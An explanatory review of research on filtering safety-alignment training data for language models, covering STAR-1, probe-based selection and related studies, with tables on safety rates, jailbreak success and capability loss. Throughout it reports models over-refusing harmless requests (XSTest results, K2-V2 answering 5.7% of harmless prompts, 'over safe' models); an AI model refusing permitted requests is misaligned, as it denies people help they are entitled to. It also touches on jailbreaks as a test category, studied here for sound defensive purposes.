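# Discarding low-quality data in safety alignment: effects on harmlessness and on general capability

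## What safety training data is and what makes it low quality

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gets most of its knowledge from a very large body of documents. It then learns how to answer people from a much smaller set of examples that developers write or generate. Safety alignment is the part of this later training that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or answer them harmlessly. Many of the examples are poor. Some have the wrong label or contain bad reasoning, and some repeat a stock refusal that appears hundreds of times in the data. Discarding such examples may change how often the finished model gives harmful answers and how well it does ordinary work such as mathematics and coding.

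### Where safety examples enter training

The Olmo 3 models are useful for illustrating the stages of training because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published the data for every stage. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary documents. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including crawled web text and academic papers. This produces a base model, which has much knowledge but no particular tendency to refuse requests. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, gave the 7-billion-parameter base model harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench test set and found 39.0% of its answers unsafe.

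Supervised fine-tuning comes next. Each example pairs a request with the answer the model should give, and training raises the probability of that answer, token by token. An invented safety example pairs the request "How can I read my flatmate's messages without her noticing?" with the answer "I can't help with reading someone's messages in secret. If something is worrying you, it may be better to raise it with her." Safety examples are a small part of the fine-tuning data. For Olmo 3 Think 7B, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples (4%) come from safety datasets. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, wrote the reasoning and answers in those safety examples.

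After that the developers train on preference pairs. A pair holds one request and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For the flatmate's messages, the chosen answer could be the refusal above and the rejected one "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked on the table." The method used for Olmo 3 is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model now gives to answer y on request x, and π₀(y|x) for the probability it gave before this stage began. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r, training increases

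log [π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − log [π(r|x) / π₀(r|x)].

Training on a preference pair makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. About 12,000 of the 200,000 pairs for Olmo 3 Think (6%) use safety prompts.

Developers get their pairs of answers in different ways. For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had people and AI models compare answers together, and recorded separately which answer was more helpful and which was safer, because the more helpful answer is often not the safer one. A newer method, used in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), takes both answers from the model being trained. The model answers each harmful request several times, and the request yields a pair if the model refused at least once and answered unsafely at least once.

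The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a program or another model scores them. Olmo 3's prompts for this stage cover instruction following, mathematics, coding and general chat, but have no safety category, so most of the explicit safety training happens in the two earlier stages. Measurements by Latif and colleagues are consistent with this. For the Think version, the unsafe share on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after supervised fine-tuning, rose somewhat after DPO, and ended at 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Some of the early drop may come from the other 96% of the fine-tuning data, because comparing these checkpoints doesn't separate its effect from that of the safety data.

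### Four kinds of low-quality example

"Low quality" covers several different faults, and a filter that catches one may miss the others entirely.

The most obvious fault is a preference pair with the wrong label. If someone marks "Wait until she leaves her phone unlocked" as the chosen answer, the expression above changes sign and training pushes the model towards the harmful answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports many pairs with misleading labels in two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. An annotator can mark a harmful answer as chosen without making a mistake, if the task is to pick the safer of two harmful answers. A bad answer in the rejected place is not a fault. Ettinger and colleagues left their rejected answers unfiltered because they suspected that errors there may give the model a useful contrast.

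A correctly labelled answer can still get a low score from a judge, which is usually another language model that grades answers against written criteria. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade each example on whether the reasoning and answer were safe, whether they applied only the relevant safety rules, and whether the reasoning was coherent and matched the answer. Suppose an answer refuses to help with the flatmate's messages because reading them would infringe her copyright. The refusal is right, but the answer would lose marks for applying an irrelevant rule. A model trained on it might learn the bad reason along with the refusal.

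Formulaic refusals are harder to spot because the fault is in the repetition, and a judge grading one example at a time could easily pass most of them. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a training set in which a thousand different harmful questions are all followed by the same thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. Some evidence suggests that stock wording matters. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), models trained only on the reasons for refusing turned away fewer harmless requests than models trained on refusal statements, with or without reasons. This held at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples.

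The remaining kind appears unrelated to safety. A bulleted packing list for a hiking trip is a helpful answer to a harmless request, yet training on examples like it can weaken a model's refusals. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, recount earlier experiments in which the most damaging harmless examples were disproportionately lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. Content filters struggle to catch these examples because they contain nothing harmful, so a filter has to estimate how training on each one would change the model. "Low quality" is an imperfect label for them, because a worked sum that weakens refusals may still teach arithmetic well. Discarding such examples to improve harmlessness could therefore plausibly reduce capability.

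### Quality filtering and topic filtering

Discarding any of these four kinds is quality filtering: the developer drops an example because it is a bad guide to the behaviour wanted. Topic filtering discards documents because of the dangerous subject they cover, however well written they are. A clear and accurate chapter on culturing a dangerous pathogen would pass a quality filter and fail a topic filter. A muddled refusal to discuss the same pathogen might do the reverse. (Ettinger and colleagues use "topic filtering" for something milder, the removal of irrelevant requests such as those for images.)

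Quality filtering of safety data affects how a model responds to a request, while topic filtering, which makes most sense in pretraining, is meant to affect what the model knows. A model can become more reluctant to help with harm without losing hazardous knowledge, as happened with Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues tested the Think 7B model on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, the share of safe answers on HarmBench rose from 67.8% to 75.4%, but the model also got slightly better at answering the WMDP questions, with its error rate falling from 46.4% to 42.7%.

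### Measuring harmlessness and capability

The usual measure of harmlessness is the safety rate, the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that an automated judge rates as safe. Wang and colleagues compute it over 1,033 requests from four test sets, using Meta's safety classifier, Llama Guard, as the judge. Many studies report the attack success rate, the share of requests or attacks that produce a harmful answer, so a lower rate is safer. With the same requests and the same judge, the two rates add up to 100%. Some of the requests are jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request to get past the model's refusals.

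Both figures depend heavily on the judge. When Ji and colleagues compared several classifiers, the original Llama Guard detected 59% of the unsafe answers and its successor 87%. Judges also differ in what they rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared a judge that rates answers as safe or harmful with one that rates them as refusing or complying, and found that the two can support different conclusions about the same fine-tuning. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues from earlier experiments that judges can also be swayed by surface cues, such as the presence of a refusal. This is a more serious problem for work on data quality, because formulaic refusals always contain that cue, and such a judge may overrate the safety of models trained on them.

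The choice of requests also affects measured safety. Ettinger and colleagues found that DPO raised Olmo 3 Think 7B's share of safe answers on HarmBench from 67.8% to 72.7%. Latif and colleagues used a different judge and the SORRY-Bench requests, and found that the same DPO stage made the model less safe. So small differences in safety rate between two studies probably mean little.

A more serious problem with the safety rate is that a model can reach 100% by refusing everything, since every request in the test is harmful and a refusal counts as safe. The rate doesn't measure whether the model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, describe such a model as "perfectly harmless but also completely useless". The problem arises in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which reports a control experiment with refusals as the training targets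 but leaves it unresolved because a model that refuses indiscriminately would satisfy every safety metric in the study.

XSTest is the standard check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. It has 250 safe prompts, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones that differ from them by small edits, such as asking about killing a person instead of a Python process. It includes the unsafe prompts because a model that complied with everything would score perfectly on the safe ones. Röttger and colleagues reviewed the answers by hand and found that Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%.

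A high average safety score can hide a model's refusal of harmless requests. K2-V2 Instruct, a 70-billion-parameter model from LLM360, had the highest average safety score, 88.5, among the eight large reasoning models and checkpoints that Ettinger and colleagues compared. On WildJailbreak, a test of jailbreak-style prompts, it refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. It still scored 87.9 on XSTest, so it was not refusing everything, but it had apparently learned to refuse prompts worded like attacks. Judging a data filter fairly therefore requires results on both harmful and harmless requests, preferably from more than one test.

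General capability is simpler to score because the questions have known answers. MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems. The score on both is the percentage of correct answers. A drop in that score after safety alignment is called the safety tax, a term from Huang and colleagues. Some benchmarks are too noisy to show a small safety tax. Across repeated runs, Ettinger and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of about 0.25 points on a mathematics benchmark and nearly 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The AIME 2024 mathematics exam has only 30 problems, so one extra mistake lowers the score by 3.3 points.

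### The comparison that would answer the question

To measure the effect of discarding low-quality examples, a researcher would train two copies of one model on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, varying only the quality of the examples. The researcher would then run the same tests of harmlessness, over-refusal and capability on both copies.

The equal numbers are needed because a filter usually shrinks the dataset, by amounts that vary widely. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), where models generate their own safety examples, a filter for unsafe answers removed 12.86% of one small model's answers to harmful requests and 0.16% of a larger model's. With the same number of passes over the data, a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps. A model with less safety training tends to change less, and it might keep its mathematical ability for that reason alone. Training on a random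 subset of the same size as the filtered one would be a simple control.

Matching the number of examples does not isolate the effect of quality if the datasets differ in other ways. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into fine-tuning on school mathematics problems. Adding more examples from the BeaverTails dataset made the models less safe, while a small number from Aegis made them much safer. The paper attributes this to quality, which is plausible, but the two datasets come from different sources, so their subjects or style could explain the result instead.

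A developer with enough computing power can run a well-controlled comparison of safety training methods. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained two models with the same architecture, the same amount of safety training and the same other data. They trained one to refuse harmful requests and the other to give the most useful answer that is still safe. The experiment tested the style of the answers, and few studies of low-quality data are as well controlled.

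## Keeping 1,000 of 41,000 safety examples (STAR-1)

STAR-1 comes close to a controlled comparison of this kind. Wang and colleagues assembled about 41,000 safety examples, had a judge score them, and kept 1,000 of those that received full marks. They trained models on these and, for comparison, on 1,000 examples with middling scores.

### From 529,816 requests to 1,000 examples

Wang and colleagues started with 529,816 harmful requests from 18 existing datasets, two of which, WildJailbreak and BeaverTails, supplied about 84% of the total. Many requests were near-copies of each other, so they removed duplicates in three passes. They first dropped requests that shared a run of words, usually five to eight, with another request, then those with very similar vocabulary, and finally those that a sentence-comparison model rated as close in meaning. They also dropped requests that closely resembled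 questions in their own tests. These steps removed 92% of the requests, leaving 40,961 to be scored for quality.

GPT-4o then sorted the requests into eight categories, such as self-harm, privacy and criminal behaviour. Wang and colleagues wrote a short policy for each category, drawing on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They gave DeepSeek-R1 each request with the matching policy, and it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. The training examples leave out the policy, so the model being trained has to learn the rules from the reasoning. In one example, a user wants to find out where witnesses live to threaten them. DeepSeek-R1 cites the rule on harassment in its reasoning, discusses whether to offer any other information, and then refuses in three sentences.

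Wang and colleagues then filtered the examples for quality. GPT-4o graded each one from 0 to 10 on safety, on the use of relevant rules only, and on the soundness of the reasoning. They kept only the 2,368 examples (about 6%) that scored 10 on all three. This standard is severe, because one or two unnecessary mentions of a rule lower the score for relevant rules to 8. The filter therefore probably removed many safe and sensible answers.

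The last step balanced the set across sources and categories. For an example x, let p_s be the share of the remaining examples that come from the same source, and p_c the share that belong to the same category. The discard value of x is

p_s × p_c, if both shares are at least average, and 0 otherwise.

Wang and colleagues repeatedly removed the example with the highest value until 1,000 were left. The procedure involves no random draw, although they call the value a probability.

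Suppose there are ten examples from two sources, A and B, in two categories, fraud and privacy. Five are fraud examples from A, two are privacy examples from A, one is a fraud example from B and two are privacy examples from B. With two sources and two categories, the average share is 0.5. Source A has 7 of the 10 examples and fraud has 6, so each fraud example from A has a value of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Every other example has a value of 0 because its source or category has a below-average share. The method removes one fraud example from A, which lowers the value of the remaining four to 6/9 × 5/9, or about 0.37, and then removes two more. Fraud now has only 3 of the 7 remaining examples, which is below average, while privacy has 4. The method therefore removes a privacy example from A next, with a value of 4/7 × 4/7, or about 0.33. That leaves three examples from each source and three in each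 category.

In the real data, balancing removed 1,368 of the examples with full marks, more than half of them. These examples all had the same scores, so this step did not filter for quality. But it does affect the comparison with medium-scoring examples, because a more varied set may be better to train on.

### Results on five models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five reasoning models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's output. Training took five passes over the 1,000 examples, or 40 updates to the model. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight GPUs.

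| Model size (billions of parameters) | Safety before | Safety after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35.8 | 90.3 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| 7 | 45.4 | 93.3 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| 8 | 55.7 | 94.6 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| 14 | 64.5 | 95.6 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| 32 | 68.4 | 96.1 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Safety is the mean safety rate on four sets of harmful requests, and reasoning is the mean score on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. On average the models gained 40 points of safety and lost 1.1 points of reasoning, though the 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.3 points of reasoning. Larger models gained less safety, mainly because they were safer to begin with. The ordinary instruction-following versions, which had already had safety training, scored between 80.7 and 88.0 on the same harmful requests. After training on STAR-1, every reasoning model scored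 higher on safety than its ordinary counterpart.

The reasoning figures are much less reliable than the safety figures. The reasoning average gives equal weight to five tests that range from 30 questions (AIME 2024) to 12,102 (MMLU-Pro). One AIME question changes the average by about 0.7 points, so two more wrong answers are enough to produce a "safety tax" of 1.3 points. The 32-billion-parameter model got two fewer AIME questions right after training, but its average rose because it solved twelve more of the 164 coding tasks in HumanEval and ten more of the 198 science questions in GPQA.

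MMLU-Pro gives the most stable scores of the five tests because it has so many questions. Four of the five models did slightly better on it after training, and the mean change was a gain of 0.2 points. This suggests that training on STAR-1 caused little or no loss of general knowledge. It may still have slightly weakened other abilities, since the models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters all lost between 3.0 and 5.5 points on both GPQA and HumanEval. Each of those losses amounts to only six to eleven questions.

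### High scores against medium scores

These results show that STAR-1 works, but not that the filter is the reason. To test the filter, Wang and colleagues trained the two smallest models on the medium-scoring set and on SafeChain, an earlier dataset of 40,000 safety examples with reasoning. They used either all of SafeChain or a random 1,000 examples from it.

| Training data | Safety, 1.5B | Reasoning, 1.5B | Safety, 7B | Reasoning, 7B |
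|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 35.8 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, random 1,000 | 66.1 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, all 40,000 | 71.3 | 40.0 | 70.6 | 59.7 |
| STAR-1 pool, medium-scoring 1,000 | 76.0 | 41.6 | 83.9 | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, high-scoring 1,000 | 90.3 | 43.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 |

Training on the high-scoring set gave a safety rate 14.3 points higher for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 9.4 points higher for the 7-billion-parameter model. Both models scored higher on all four sets of requests, by 5.7 to 20.5 points. The choice of test requests is unlikely to explain gaps this large, because it gives each average a standard error of about 1.5 points at most. Repeating the training might also change the scores, but the published tables give only one score per setting, so they don't show by how much.

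However, the filter accounts for the smaller part of the improvement. Training on medium-scoring examples raised safety by 40.2 points in the smaller model and 38.5 in the larger one, roughly three quarters to four fifths of the total gain from STAR-1's full-score examples.

The comparison shows no clear effect on reasoning. At 1.5 billion parameters, the high-scoring set leads by 1.4 points, almost all of it from twelve GPQA questions. The two models had identical scores on AIME and MATH-500. A GPQA score near 30% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a gap of twelve questions, or 6.1 points, could easily be chance. At 7 billion parameters, the high-scoring set is 0.3 points behind, a smaller difference than one AIME question would make. These data are too noisy to detect a real effect on capability of a point or so.

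### What the comparison leaves open

Wang and colleagues took the medium-scoring examples from the pool of 41,000 and report an average score of 7.7, but they give no rule for choosing them, so it is hard to tell exactly what was wrong with these examples. They balanced the high-scoring set by source and category but don't mention doing the same for this one. If they didn't, some of the safety gap could come from differences in variety rather than quality.

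An average of 7.7 can also reflect different faults. Some examples may contain a safe answer that cites too many rules, and others may contain partly harmful advice. Discarding examples with harmful advice should make a model safer. It would be more surprising, and more useful to know, if discarding those with superfluous rules did too. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

The two sets also contain different requests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of answer quality. A blatantly harmful request is probably easier to answer perfectly than an ambiguous one, so a filter that keeps only examples with full marks may select for blatant requests. A cleaner experiment would use the same 1,000 requests in both sets, with better answers in one than in the other.

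Perhaps the most important missing result for developers is a training run on all 41,000 examples. A developer who already has the full pool needs to know whether to discard 40,000 examples, and comparing two sets of 1,000 doesn't answer that. Wang and colleagues report no such run in their main results, and they trained all five of their released models on the 1,000. The full pool has been public since April 2025, so other researchers could do the experiment.

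In the SafeChain rows, going from 1,000 random examples to all 40,000 raised safety by 5.2 points in the smaller model and 3.5 in the larger one. More data of the same quality helped a little, and the same might be true of the STAR-1 pool. The average reasoning score fell by about a point in both models, but at 1.5 billion parameters nearly all of that drop comes from a difference of two AIME questions.

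Wang and colleagues take these rows as evidence for a stronger claim, that quality can matter more than quantity, because the high-scoring 1,000 beat all 40,000 SafeChain examples by an average of 20.9 points of safety. Quality can matter more, but the two datasets differ in much more than the final filter, and even the medium-scoring set beat the whole of SafeChain in average safety. They plausibly credit the advantage to the reasoning in their examples, which cites specific rules. The advantage also varies by test. On StrongREJECT, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, the full SafeChain data gave a safety rate of 64.9% at both model sizes, against 93.3% and 99.0% for STAR-1. On harmful requests from real conversations (WildChat), STAR-1 was only 1.6 and 4.1 points ahead.

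Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that an example's quality depends partly on the model trained on it. They removed the reasoning from STAR-1 and trained models on the answers alone. The three reasoning models they tested were on average 18.5 points less safe than when trained on the full examples, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was 36.2 points less safe. Three ordinary instruction-following models were 3.6 points safer without the reasoning. GPT-4o's scores don't reflect this difference, or which requests a particular model already refuses.

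### Re-tests by other groups

Strict filtering of the data did not keep the loss in reasoning small in a different training set-up. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained another reasoning model, s1.1-7B, on the same 1,000 examples. Average safety on three sets of requests rose from 38.3 to 98.4, but average reasoning on four tests fell from 57.8 to 40.7. A likely cause of the larger loss is their learning rate, which sets the size of each update and was five times the one Wang and colleagues used. The model and the mix of tests also differed, and a limit of 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together may have cut some solutions short.

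Xie and colleagues also trained on just ten STAR-1 examples, and average safety still reached 98.2%. If ten examples are enough to reach that score, a very high safety rate is weak evidence for the quality of the other 990. This problem affects the comparison between high- and medium-scoring examples less, because models trained on the medium-scoring sets stayed well short of 100%.

STAR-1 was less effective against jailbreaks than against plainly harmful requests in *STAR-S* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compared it with a new method on two 14-billion-parameter models. After training on STAR-1, both models gave safe answers to about 99% of plainly harmful requests, but across six sets of jailbreaks they averaged 57% and 62%. These averages were still much higher than the 22% and 21% before training, but training on data made with the prompts of another method, RealSafe-R1, gave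 84% and 86%.

WildJailbreak was the only jailbreak test in the original experiments, and the training portion of the same dataset was the largest source of STAR-1's requests. Wang and colleagues removed close matches to the test questions, but their models had probably still been trained on similar styles of attack. This may partly explain why scores were lower on the broader test. A filter that grades examples one at a time also cannot detect that a kind of attack is missing from the data.

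### Over-refusal and its repair

Every request in STAR-1 is meant to be harmful, so it has no examples of harmless requests being answered helpfully. Wang and colleagues found signs of over-refusal on XSTest. They scored each full answer as 100%, each partial refusal as 50% and each full refusal as 0%, and two of their models averaged 68.9%. In a re-test by Xie and colleagues, the score fell from 100% before training to 49.2% afterwards, and to 30.2% when they trained on only ten examples.

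This matters for the central comparison because the table for high- and medium-scoring examples has no XSTest column. The high-scoring set may have taught the models to recognise harm better, or may only have made them refuse more requests of all kinds.

To reduce the over-refusal, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each of the 1,000 STAR-1 requests as a similar but harmless one. For example, a request for help sending the user's boss a link that would infect his computer became a request for help sending him a link to security tips. DeepSeek-R1 answered the new requests, and GPT-4o graded the answers for safety, reasoning and willingness to help. Wang and colleagues then added 100, 500 or all 915 of the examples that received full marks to the original training set.

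The XSTest score rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, and average reasoning rose from 56.3 to 57.2, a change about as small and uncertain as the others. Safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. Wang and colleagues call this a modest compromise, which is fair given how much the models had improved, but the share of unsafe answers rose by more than half, from 6.0% to 9.7%.

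## Choosing 700 of 40,000 examples by the model's own failures

GPT-4o's score for each STAR-1 example didn't depend on which model would be trained on it. But a model that already refuses a request may learn little from another example of refusing it, however good the answer is. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how strongly the model to be trained tended towards refusing each request, and kept the requests where that tendency collapsed just before the answer.

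### Scoring an example by the drop

Their tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity at one token and estimates the probability that the model will refuse. If h is the list of numbers representing that activity, then

P(refusal) = σ(w·h + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The probe was over 95% accurate on held-out examples.

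In poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's score rose as the model thought about a harmful request, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall. The probe may partly detect a harmful subject rather than a tendency to refuse, because the refusals in its training data all answered harmful requests and the other answers all answered harmless ones. But Yin and colleagues found a few attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that lowered the score, and switching them off cut the attack success rate of poorly aligned models to below 10%, so the score seems connected to refusing.

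The selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, gives each example the value I − I′, where I is the probe's score on the plateau, while the model is thinking, and I′ is the probe's score at the end.

Suppose a model gets three harmful requests. For a phishing email, the score holds at 0.90, then falls to 0.20, a drop of 0.70. For bomb-making instructions, it goes from 0.95 to 0.93, a drop of 0.02. For a request hidden inside a role-play, it peaks at 0.25 and ends at 0.10, a drop of 0.15. If the method can keep only one example, it keeps the phishing email, which has the largest drop. It skips the bomb request because the model already refuses it. It also skips the role-play, although the model will probably answer it, because the model had little tendency to refuse it.

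### 700 examples against the full set

Yin and colleagues applied this to 40,000 training examples from WildJailbreak and kept the 700 with the largest drops. For comparison, they also selected unsafe cases with keyword rules, which kept 21,566 examples, and with Llama Guard as a judge, which kept 5,616. They trained two of DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on each set. Each cell below gives the percentage for the 7-billion-parameter model, then for the 8-billion-parameter model.

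| Training data | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 / 32.0 | 38.0 / 19.0 | 45.4 / 42.7 | 41.8 / 40.7 |
| All 40,000 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 1.0 / 2.0 | 42.9 / 40.7 | 39.9 / 41.3 |
| Rules, 21,566 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 5.2 | 43.4 / 40.8 | 40.8 / 40.9 |
| LLM judge, 5,616 | 1.5 / 4.0 | 1.8 / 6.5 | 43.7 / 40.8 | 40.4 / 40.5 |
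| Largest drops, 700 | 3.0 / 5.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 44.7 / 41.7 | 41.2 / 41.4 |

Training on the 700 examples removed most of the harmful answers. Yin and colleagues call the result comparable to training on the full set, which is a little generous, since the attack success rate averaged 5.0% across the four tests with 700 examples and 1.6% with all 40,000. The gap was wider on the disguised requests of WildJailbreak than on the plain requests of JailbreakBench. One would expect this from a method that skips requests the model doesn't recognise as harmful, though results from two models are weak evidence for it.

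Training on the smallest set reduced general capability the least. Training on the full dataset lowered MMLU-Pro scores by 2.5 and 2.0 points, which is probably more than noise on a test of about 12,000 questions, while training on the 700 examples lowered them by 0.7 and 1.0. ARC-Challenge has too few science questions to distinguish the methods.

However, the selection method may have little to do with how well the model kept its general capability. Training made one pass through the data with four examples per update, so the full set took about 10,000 updates and the 700 examples took 175. The drop in MMLU-Pro score shrinks roughly in step with the size of the set, whichever selection method is used. A random 700 might have preserved capability just as well, and perhaps provided much of the safety gain too, since Xie and colleagues found that very little data is enough to make a reasoning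 model start refusing. The results table doesn't include a random 700, and Yin and colleagues report no test of over-refusal.

### Quality for one model

The value I − I′ depends on the request and the model but not on the answer the example teaches, so a request scores the same whether its refusal is clumsy or excellent. This differs from STAR-1's idea of quality because it measures how much a particular model has left to learn. The ranking should therefore change when the model changes, or even partway through training.

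*DataRx* provides better evidence for this idea because it kept the answers constant. It divided harmful requests from the Aegis dataset into those a model already refused and those it answered unsafely, then gave every request the same one-sentence refusal. Mixing the unsafely answered requests into later fine-tuning led to lower attack success rates than mixing in the already refused ones, on all three models tested. The text of the answers can't explain that difference, although the requests the model failed on may also differ from the others in subject or difficulty.

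*DataRx* also measures how much an ordinary check of the examples helps. Llama 3 8B had an average attack success rate of 20.2% after fine-tuning on seven everyday tasks. Adding 1% of random BeaverTails examples raised this to 59.2%. Using only real refusals of harmful requests, balanced by category, lowered it to 27.9%, still worse than adding nothing. Choosing refusals by how far they differed from the model's own answers lowered it to 13.7%. All of these sets were the same size, and accuracy on the everyday tasks barely changed. So discarding examples that were bad for any model accounted for about 31 points of the improvement, and choosing what this model lacked accounted for another 14. On the cleaner Aegis data, random examples already gave 7.5%, so either step could improve the rate much less.

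### When more safety data makes a model over-cautious

Filtering also makes a dataset smaller, and the number of safety examples matters by itself. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, all made in the same way, to 20,000 general ones. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make the model much less harmful. With 2,000, it responded over-cautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts. Its scores on three standard benchmarks moved by no more than 0.4 points, so the over-caution would not have shown up in a capability test.

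Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used much more data in *Equilibrate RLHF* and found that capability fell as well. They mixed safety examples with about 260,000 general ones and trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. The results for Qwen2 are below. Safety is the safety rate on difficult real requests from their company Alibaba's search app, and general capability is the average of twelve benchmarks.

| Safety data and method | Safety | General capability |
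|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.5 | 79.5 |
| 20,000 examples, DPO | 69.9 | 79.3 |
| 60,000 examples, DPO | 76.6 | 71.0 |
| 14,000 chosen examples, DPO | 75.3 | 80.3 |
| 14,000 chosen examples, new method | 90.8 | 80.4 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that simply adding safety data makes a model "over safe" instead of "truly safe", meaning that it refuses more often without learning what makes a request dangerous. Their results partly support this. Going from 20,000 to 60,000 examples made both models safer on all three sets of harmful requests, but each model's general capability fell by about eight points.

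The paper doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests, but the Qwen2 results contain an indirect sign of such refusals. All twelve scores ended 9% to 12% below their starting values, in subjects as different as Chinese reading comprehension and coding. A model that refused about one question in ten, whatever the subject, would produce that pattern. General damage to the model could too, and Llama 3's losses varied much more.

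Of the 14,000 examples, about 10,000 contained dangerous facts or terms, 3,000 had harmful intent without any such terms, and 1,000 had both. Tan and colleagues chose these proportions because safety on requests with harmful intent stopped improving after a few thousand examples, while safety on dangerous facts kept improving. With ordinary DPO, training on this mixture made the model nearly as safe as training on 60,000 examples did, with no visible loss of capability. The further rise in safety from about 75 to 91 came from a new training method, which masks out the less significant parts of each answer so that the model learns from the key ones. The data therefore doesn't account for the whole gap between 76.6 and 90.8.

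The share of safety data in the mix may matter more than the number of examples. For *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Brazilian-Portuguese model, the developers added many more refusal examples but kept the amount of general data fixed. General data fell from about 49% of the mix to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled, although they measured this on only 34 harmless prompts.

### 2,400 examples with harmless requests included

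*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares its dataset with random sets of equal size, a comparison that Yin and colleagues left out. The dataset, Less Is Safer, has 1,200 harmful requests and 1,200 harmless ones that look harmful.

To choose the harmful requests, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable subject such as biological weapons. If a feature is active in a share p of safety prompts and a share q of general prompts, its safety score is

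log [p / (1 − p)] − log [q / (1 − q)].

A positive score marks the feature as related to safety. The method then repeatedly picks the request that adds the most new safety features per word. A 17-word question about hiding corporate fraud and exploiting legal loopholes ranked 8th, while a 212-word request that repeatedly brought up the justification of violent protest ranked 18,773rd.

For the other half, one model rewrote harmless requests until a safety classifier flagged them, and another checked that they were still harmless. A third wrote answers that helped with the harmless part. The table compares the resulting dataset with random samples of two larger datasets and with those datasets in full, all using the same training settings. "Safe" is the average safety rate on harmful requests, and "answered" is the average share of harmless requests that the model didn't refuse.

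| Training data | Safe, Llama 3.1 8B | Answered, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe, Qwen3.5 9B | Answered, Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less Is Safer, 2,400 | 95.6 | 72.3 | 90.3 | 84.1 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random 2,400 | 97.7 | 48.0 | 94.9 | 64.6 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all 19,000 | 98.0 | 50.8 | 97.3 | 59.7 |
| WildJailbreak, random 2,400 | 82.3 | 63.2 | 89.8 | 66.8 |
| WildJailbreak, all 262,000 | 89.3 | 71.5 | 89.9 | 71.5 |

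Less Is Safer made both models less safe than 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge, the source of its harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests they answered was about 20 to 24 percentage points higher. Most of that gain comes from the harmless half of its training examples. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on 2,400 of the harmful requests alone, it was 97.9% safe but answered only 43.5% of harmless requests. When they trained it on 2,400 of the harmless requests alone, it was 72.6% safe and answered 81.9%.

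More data didn't always increase refusals, either. Going from 2,400 WildJailbreak examples to all 262,000 made both models answer more harmless requests, probably because WildJailbreak includes harmless requests with helpful answers. In a smaller test, the kind of example affected over-refusal far more than the number of examples did. Going from 600 to 1,800 harmful requests left over-refusal between 11% and 13%, while adding 1,200 harmless requests to 1,200 harmful ones cut it from 12.0% to 1.4%.

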